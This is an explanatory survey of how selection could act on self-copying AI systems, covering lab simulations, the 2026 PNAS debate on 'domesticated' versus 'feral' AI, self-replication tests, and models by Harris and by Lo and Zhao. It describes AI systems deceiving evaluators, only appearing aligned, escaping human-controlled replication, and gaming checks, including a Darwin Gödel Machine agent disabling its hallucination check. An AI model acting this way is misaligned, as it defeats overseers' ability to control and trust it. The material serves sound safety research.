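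In Schmidgall and Hays's experiments with a two-legged walking robot whose movements included random noise, lifespans would start to rise, then crash, and sometimes the whole population died. This was probably because each organism had only one life, so a good controller could be lost through bad luck. A genetic algorithm would usually average several trials. Schmidgall and Hays instead made 90% of copies exact and let them land in any cell, which gives a good controller several lives. If bad luck kills a good controller early in 30% of lives, for example, it eliminates all of three exact copies only 2.7% of the time. Unlike PolyWorld's list of the fittest, this remedy still lets conditions in the simulated world determine which organisms are removed.

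### Inheriting the rules of variation

If agents inherit the way they produce variants, lineages that produce successful variants can spread, and so can lineages that copy themselves exactly. AutoDoG and *Hyperagents* both have this feature, but a fixed program chooses the parents in their main experiments. This inheritance therefore changes which candidates are available, but does not by itself change what selects among them. An experimenter can regain control over variation by freezing the code that makes the edits, or by accepting only variants that someone has approved.

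In the neutral version of Pilgrim's market, parents and removals were chosen at random, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero on average and any steady change comes from the mutations. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs this could be chance, but Claude may also tend to make instructions more thorough whenever it rewrites them. Pilgrim and colleagues used the same rewriting instruction for every agent. If each lineage had carried its own, this tendency could itself have evolved, and the token market would presumably have favoured lineages that rewrote their prompts to be shorter.

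### Running without resets

In a run without resets, an agent can affect its descendants through the food it stores, the notes it leaves or the land it depletes. Selection can then favour behaviour that helps only later, such as feeding a child that stays nearby.

Running an agent continuously doesn't by itself produce selection among agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, describe a recent system, Continual Harness, in which an agent built on a foundation model improves its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. These changes accumulate, but the agent never copies itself, so it can't outreproduce other agents.

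An experimenter can restart such a system from a saved version, which discards everything that has changed since. A milder reset wipes the world, including stored food and written notes, but keeps the survivors' genomes and the inherited changes in them.

### Other lineages and outside resources

Adding other evolving lineages makes fitness depend on the population. If a program still selects by score, the result is competitive coevolution, as with Hillis's sorting networks and parasites. The experimenter can end the coevolution by freezing the opponents.

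Of the six features, access to outside resources probably matters most for whether a loss of control can be reversed, because most ways of regaining control depend on the experimenter owning what the agents need. Raising the price of a copy is pointless if agents can buy computing elsewhere, and restarting one machine doesn't affect copies on another. An agent that can't copy itself gains no descendants from outside resources, and the experimenter can remove its access by isolating the system, but isolating the original no longer helps once copies exist outside.

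### Seven systems compared

The systems in this table differ most in who starts the copying and who removes the losers.

| System | Who starts a copy | What the parent pays | What removes an individual | Inherited rules of variation | Resets | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | The program | Nothing | The program, usually by score | Usually none | Usually before every test | Rivals for places |
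| Population-based training | A low scorer's worker | Nothing | Overwriting, by rank | Training settings | None, training continues | Rivals for workers |
| AlphaEvolve | The program | Nothing | The program, by correctness and score | Optional, through evolving prompts | Before every test | Rivals for places |
| Avida | The organism | Running time, which tasks increase | A newborn, at random | None, the system sets the error rates | None | Rivals for cells |
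| Tierra | The organism | Processor time, which every program gets | The reaper, mainly by age | None, the system flips bits | None | Hosts, parasites and rivals |
| Geb | The agent | Nothing | Other agents | None | None | Mates and killers |
| Deployed AI agents in 2026 | Usually a person or company | Usually nothing, since customers pay | Usually a person or company | Some agents rewrite their prompts, tools or memory | Varies, many keep memories | The internet, customers and other agents |

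None of the six laboratory systems relies on outside resources, so an experimenter could end any of them by stopping the program. In the world of Bejjani and colleagues, agents gather the material for their children and die of thirst or hunger. This world has more of the six features than any laboratory system in the table, but it also runs entirely on the researchers' computers.

Deployed AI agents have plenty of contact with outside resources, and many keep notes from one session to the next. But people normally start them, pay for their computing and can switch them off. An agent that earned money and spent it on further copies of itself would combine access to outside resources with control over its own reproduction, which are mostly separate today.

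### An assessment for AI agents

Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" for systems of this kind. They want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable a model is. The assessment would cover five properties:

1. Autonomous replication, or the creation of new instances.
2. Prompts, memories, adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model), tools, code or policies that persist and pass to later agents.
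3. Ways of producing variation, such as rewriting, further training, merging models or creating tools.
4. Selection pressures from rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, market performance, survival or evasion.
5. Access to an environment through browsers, command lines, cloud computing, robots or an institution's own procedures.

Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records showing how prompts, memories, adapters and merged models descend from one another. They could release a system only if it met certain thresholds. The system could not acquire cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision. Every variant would need a signature that its developers could revoke. The agents would run in isolation, with an independent log of risky actions, and would have to pass preplanned shutdown tests, including under conditions unlike those they were trained in.

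The thresholds cover most of the ways developers can take back control of reproduction. The ban on acquiring cloud computing limits outside resources, the ban on self-deployment limits copying, and revocable signatures let developers remove a variant. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but they mostly list prohibitions and requirements, without a measured level at which a system becomes too evolvable.

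The five properties also don't distinguish between artificial and natural selection, because a company's benchmark for choosing parents and the need to avoid deletion both count as selection pressures. The Darwin Gödel Machine passes on its code, edits itself, faces selection on a benchmark and can run commands, so it has at least four of the five properties even though a fixed formula picks every parent. Assessors should probably also check who pays for each copy and who can still prevent the copying.

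### Copying and lineages

Tests have shown that some AI systems can copy themselves without being explicitly told to, and that some can spread to other machines by exploiting security weaknesses. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite both results as a reason for urgency but grant that the ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

Size makes it harder for the largest models to replicate themselves. Security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network to produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Two other kinds of replicator would avoid much of this problem.

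In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a warning that Anthropic published in October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from replicating on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion weights can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. Larger models completed the whole process in simplified tests, and small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. A population of these replicators might take days to double, but it would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

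*Personality self-replicators* discusses agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source framework that calls a language model. Such an agent can reproduce by copying just the text files, without the model, but each copy depends on outside resources, including access to a model. A provider that cut off this access could stop many copies at once, unless the copies could switch to another model.

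An agent that can copy itself doesn't necessarily start a lineage under selection. If all the copies have identical weights and instructions, some may still multiply faster because they run on better machines. Their copies would not inherit that advantage, so the average copy would get no better at spreading even as the number of copies grew.

Suppose an inherited difference in instructions makes one variant double every three days and another every four. If each starts with one copy, there would be about 1,050,000 of the first and 33,000 of the second after 60 days, so the faster variant would make up 97% of the population. This is natural selection, even without a shortage of machines and even if neither variant changes again. Adaptation would continue only if new inherited differences kept appearing, which would be easier with text files that agents can edit than with fixed weights.

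The lineage records that Rana and Singh propose would help detect selection among registered agents. For unregistered agents, investigators would need to collect early and late copies and run them in isolation under the same conditions. If the late copies spread faster, and their offspring do too, selection has probably occurred.

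## What selection favours when human control is partial

Much of the 2026 debate about evolving AI concerned cases between artificial and natural selection, where people choose which systems to copy but can't see everything they are selecting, or where some copies escape their control. Biologists and a philosopher argued about these cases in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, and researchers used two mathematical models to work out what selection would favour under particular assumptions.

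### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry started the exchange in April with a paper on *evolvable AI*, meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. In the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They count Tierra as an ecosystem, although it ran in a sandbox. They expect AI systems in an ecosystem to evolve cheating and parasitism, as Tierra's programs did.

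*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, does not consider breeding AI systems safe either. Farmers have bred animals for traits that don't affect the farmer's control over mating, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape. The paper also argues that any imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that defeat it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. It therefore calls for centralised and complete human control over AI reproduction.

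The NESS (2026) points out that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves, so domestication offers no precedent for this kind of breeding. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Developers have spent decades selecting them for playing strength, and they now far outplay every human but are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an AI agent that can write code and use the internet has some of the abilities it would need to escape.

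### The domestication argument

Boudry had already set out his main argument with his fellow philosopher Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks had argued that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and that natural selection will therefore favour selfish AIs. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, and it has produced many meek and obedient breeds because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

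Godfrey-Smith's idea of *Darwinian spaces* offers a way to describe how AI evolution differs from evolution in the wild. Each evolving population is a point in an abstract space, and each dimension measures one respect in which its evolution is more or less typical of natural selection. In the clearest cases, copying is accurate but not perfect, small changes in traits make small differences to success, and success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply without mutating.

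Boudry and Friederich place AI development far from the clearest cases of natural selection because developers borrow ideas from rival lineages, replace whole designs at once and can partly predict what a change will do. They think the most important difference is that people choose which systems survive. They call a population *domesticated* if people control its reproduction, and *feral* if it has regained that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates.

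A domesticated system can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI for lethality, much as people have bred fighting dogs. The claim is only that nobody should expect selfishness by default, even when companies compete. Airlines compete, yet flying became safer because passengers wanted safety and regulators demanded it.

The domestication argument is weakest where it moves from how a population evolves to which traits will spread. Intelligent selectors favour the traits that influence their choice, which may not be the traits they want. If a system can influence the choice by looking obedient, people who select for obedience also select for the appearance of it. The argument therefore depends on how well breeders can tell obedience from its appearance.

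### Many breeders

In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that domestication assumes central control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify the model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. Even if a company selects for docility, a platform may later select for engagement or for evading filters, and an attacker may select for offensive capability.

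Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made separate decisions, often without a plan, and their differing tastes caused lineages to diverge. If people breed AI to be addictive or to attack computers, the harm comes from their aims, not from blind evolution.

When many people each choose which copies of a model to propagate, the process is still artificial selection, but no one person can change the overall criterion or stop the copying. Suppose 1% of the copies belong to people who prefer versions that evade safety filters. If those copies double every year while the rest stay constant in number, they make up more than half of the total after seven years. This can happen even if most of the people involved select for docility throughout.

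The same disagreement arises over the Darwin Gödel Machine. The biologists see it as moving towards an ecosystem, while Boudry counts it as breeding because people set its benchmarks. Its fixed formula for choosing parents supports his view.

### Testing by outward behaviour

In their reply to Boudry's letter in PNAS, Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control. People will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour (their "phenotype"), and behavioural tests can easily miss rare catastrophic failures.

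Suppose a system fails disastrously on one task in 10,000. It has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without a failure, and would then fail about 100 times in a million tasks after release. A 95% chance of catching it would require about 30,000 tests. With only 1,000 tests, the flaw can spread if developers copy flawed systems 15% more often because they score better on other tasks, since testing removes only about 10% of the flawed systems.

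In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that testing by behaviour is risky but replies that breeders have always worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. This shows that breeding without understanding can work, but it doesn't show that it is safe. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A faulty AI model can also run as many copies at once, so a failure too rare to appear in testing may still happen often across all of them.

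They disagree about deception too. Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether it evolves or comes from training, gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help those systems gain the ability to replicate. Boudry answers that a moth's misleading wing pattern is deceptive because it helps the moth's genes spread, whereas a deployed language model's future copies don't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

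That may be true of a model that misleads a user about a train timetable, but not of one that misleads the people deciding whether to release it or build its successor from it. Boudry and Friederich also object that a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness from its breeders. Yet Ofria's programs in Avida, which had no motives, evolved to pass his test by not replicating during it. Those programs copied themselves, so the case doesn't settle what happens when people control all the copying.

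### Harris's tree of programs

Harris models that situation. People decide how much computing each AI program's descendants get, but the programs design the descendants. Let $f_n$ be the fitness that people give program $n$, and let $Q_{mn}$ be the probability that $n$ designs $m$ as its successor. If $y_n(t)$ is the amount of program $n$ in generation $t$, the next generation contains

$$y_m(t+1)=\sum_n Q_{mn}\,f_n\,y_n(t).$$

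In the Price equation, people control the selection term through $f$, and the programs control the transmission term through $Q$. The possible programs form an infinite branching tree. A biological mutation can reverse an earlier one, but Harris assumes that self-designing programs never return to an earlier design.

Current fitness can be a poor guide to how many descendants a program will have in the long run. Suppose programs design their own successors. Program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If we start with one copy of each, the first generation contains 3 descendants of A and 1 of B. The third contains 3 and 4, and the tenth contains 3 and 512.

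Harris measures this long-run success by the *lineage exponent*. If $Z_n(s)$ is the number of descendants that one copy of $n$ has after $s$ generations, then

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty}Z_n(s)^{1/s}.$$

This is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. The limit doesn't always exist, in which case Harris uses upper and lower bounds. A program's lineage exponent can't be higher than its parent's, because all of its descendants are also its parent's descendants. If every exponent exists, any lineage whose exponent has fallen below the first program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

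Fitness may not rise in this model, even though people reward whatever they like. In the simplest counterexample, each program designs exactly one successor, which is less fit than its parent. Average fitness can then fall towards zero because people have no better program to choose. Fisher's theorem rules this out only when offspring are exact copies.

Harris therefore adds a condition called *locking*. Every program must have at least a fixed probability $\eta$ of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. Suppose 100 programs have a fitness of 2. A tenth of their offspring are locked copies, and the rest are failed designs whose fitness, like that of all their descendants, is 0.5. The next generation contains 20 locked copies and 180 failures, so average fitness drops from 2 to 0.65. But the locked copies double in each generation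 while the failures halve, and the average recovers to 0.96, 1.46, 1.82 and 1.95. Without locked copies, the average would have fallen to 0.5 and stayed there.

Harris proves that with locking and an upper limit on fitness, average fitness approaches the highest level that any reachable program attains or approaches. Locking is somewhat like carrying the best candidate forward unchanged in a genetic algorithm. Locked programs eventually make up almost the entire population and no longer design anything new, which is a drawback for self-improving AI. If fitness has no upper limit, programs with very low fitness can keep reappearing in large numbers despite locking.

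### When deception adds to the score

Even where locking guarantees high fitness, it guarantees only what people reward. Harris considers a fitness with two parts,

$$f=f_C+f_D,$$

where $f_C$ comes from real capability and $f_D$ from deceiving the people who evaluate the program. He assumes that programs can have any combination of the two, and that they pass on capability and deception independently. Under locking and bounded fitness, both parts then approach their highest reachable values.

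Suppose the most capable honest program has a fitness of 5, and the best deception adds 2, giving an equally capable deceiver a fitness of 7. If both produce only exact copies and start in equal numbers, deceivers outnumber honest programs by about 29 to 1 after ten generations. Neither program needs a motive, and people control the computing throughout. This weakens the claim that deception in a domesticated population presupposes selfishness.

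The result depends on deception adding to the score without reducing capability. If deception used up effort worth 3, the deceiver's fitness would be 4 and the honest program would win with 5. Boudry also expects AI companies to respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining models and selecting against it. Harris's example leaves this out, but if evaluators remove a fraction $q$ of the deceivers, the deceivers' average fitness is $7(1-q)$, which exceeds 5 as long as $q$ is below about 29%. Above that, honest programs have the advantage, unless deceivers evolve to be harder to catch.

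Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgment. This removes the reward for fooling people but not the reward for exploiting a test, as when an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine disabled part of its hallucination check. High average fitness also does not rule out rare disasters. If a single badly misaligned program can do unlimited harm, even a small chance of one can outweigh the benefits of all the others. Müller and colleagues' concern about rare failures therefore remains even when selection works as intended.

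### Penalties and ways around them

People in Harris's model can withhold computing from any program they choose. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), some AI systems get around human control. An *aligned* system uses a fraction $c$ of its resources to help people, while a *self-directed* system uses everything to replicate itself. When people judge a system to be self-directed, they reduce its offspring by a fraction $\pi$.

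If people never misjudge a system, and an unpenalised self-directed system would have $m$ offspring, the numbers of offspring are

$$m(1-\pi)\ \text{for self-directed systems},\qquad m(1-c)\ \text{for aligned systems}.$$

Selection favours alignment whenever the penalty $\pi$ exceeds $c$, the share of a system's resources that helping people uses. If that share is 10%, a penalty of 5% is too weak, but 30% is enough, and making the penalty heavier does no harm.

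Penalising self-directed systems can do harm when people misjudge which systems are self-directed. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of misjudging a system in either direction. A self-directed system then has $m[1-(1-\varepsilon)\pi]$ offspring, because it sometimes avoids the penalty, and an aligned one has $m(1-c)(1-\varepsilon\pi)$, because it is sometimes penalised by mistake. Lo and Zhao add two types that always avoid the penalty. A *display* type remains self-directed but uses a fraction $c_D$ of its resources to look aligned. An *escape* type uses a fraction $c_E$ to replicate outside the channels that people control.

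Lo and Zhao work through an example with $c=0.10$, $\varepsilon=0.10$, $c_D=0.15$ and $c_E=0.20$. The table gives each type's offspring as a fraction of $m$.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

With the heaviest penalty, systems that only look aligned do best, because they never suffer the unfair penalties that aligned systems sometimes do. Alignment beats all three alternatives only if

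$$\frac{c}{1-2\varepsilon+c\varepsilon}<\pi<\frac{\min(c_D,c_E)-c}{\varepsilon(1-c)},$$

which in this example means a penalty between about 12% and 56%.

Better judgment widens that range. If people misjudge 5% of systems instead of 10%, selection favours aligned systems at any penalty above about 11%, including the maximum. No penalty works if people misjudge 30% of systems, or if looking aligned takes fewer resources than being aligned.

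These results qualify the biologists' rule that imperfect control selects most strongly for escape. Imperfect control can favour compliance if evading it is hard and the penalties are moderate. But the rule holds in the cases that matter most, where AI systems can easily evade control. In the model, the difficulty of evasion is also fixed, but a population that keeps evolving might find easier ways to evade.

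### After control ends

Lo and Zhao also ask whether alignment would last once people could no longer restrict replication. Helping people in general doesn't preserve alignment, because self-directed lineages also benefit from a thriving human population without contributing to it. Aligned lineages need an advantage that self-directed ones don't share, and in this model they can get one when something breaks.

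In each AI generation, there is a probability $p$ of a failure that hits every copy at once, such as a fault in shared weights or infrastructure. People then restore copies that have helped them. If AI systems can't restore themselves and people never restore the wrong copies, a completely self-directed lineage disappears at the first failure. A completely aligned one survives but grows more slowly the rest of the time. Selection favours a lineage that mixes the two behaviours, with an aligned share of

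$$f_A^*=\frac{p}{c}-(1-p)\frac{h_A}{h_H},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. Here $h_A$ measures how well AI systems can restore themselves, and $h_H$ how well people can restore them.

If failures occur in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of a system's resources, the favoured share is 20% when AI systems depend entirely on people for restoration. It falls to zero once the systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can. It also falls to zero if people choose badly which copies to restore. When systems can't restore themselves, people must restore aligned copies more than about 86% of the time and self-directed copies less than about 14% of the time to keep the share above zero.

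If people restore fully aligned and self-directed systems equally often, alignment disappears gradually. With 50 AI generations per human generation, and fully aligned systems replicating 5% less than self-directed ones in each AI generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls by a factor of about 13 in one human generation. Alignment that people established by controlling replication could therefore look secure for some years after they lost that control.

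The share of aligned activity that selection favours may also be too small for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity increases human population growth and self-directed activity reduces it, more so as AI becomes more abundant. In one set of simulations, more people could restore more systems, which favoured more alignment, but AI numbers were also growing. Within ten human generations, alignment reached the level that secured continued human growth in 52% of 1,000 runs, which differed only in when failures happened.

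Lo and Zhao don't present these figures as forecasts, since nobody knows the real values. Their result also assumes that copies in a lineage choose independently whether to help, but copies of one model share weights and may well behave alike. If all copies made the same choice, a lineage could no longer spread its risk, and selection would normally favour full alignment or none.

### Who controls copying in each account

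Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who controls copying.

| Account | Who controls copying | Where variants come from | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudry and Friederich on present AI | People | Mostly engineers | What people want, often docility |
| The ecosystem scenario | No human breeder | Changes that copies inherit | Whatever helps replication, including cheating |
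| Harris | People, through computing resources | The programs themselves | Whatever people reward, including successful deception |
| Lo and Zhao, under control | People, except where systems evade them | A fixed set of types | Alignment, if penalties are moderate and evasion is expensive |
| Lo and Zhao, after control | AI systems, with human help after failures | A fixed set of types | Some alignment, while systems need people who choose well |

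The domestication argument describes present AI systems fairly well, since people or companies still make most copies of them. Deception arises even in Harris's model, which also assumes that humans control copying, so this control isn't enough to prevent deception if evaluators can be fooled. Neither mathematical model shows that selfish AI is likely. Harris leaves out interaction between AI systems, and Lo and Zhao assume self-directed systems from the start.

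Both sides of the PNAS exchange agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape by accident or through malice. Müller and colleagues consider that prospect close enough to call for immediate regulation, citing tests in which AI systems copied themselves.

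They differ more on what would follow. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which obedient AIs help to hunt down feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But a parasite usually needs its host, and in Lo and Zhao's model the outcome depends heavily on whether AI systems need people. When the systems can't recover from failures without people, a shrinking human population also weakens the AI population, so the AI population can't drive human numbers to zero. Systems that can recover and grow on their own lack that limit, and in the model they can keep multiplying while the human population declines.
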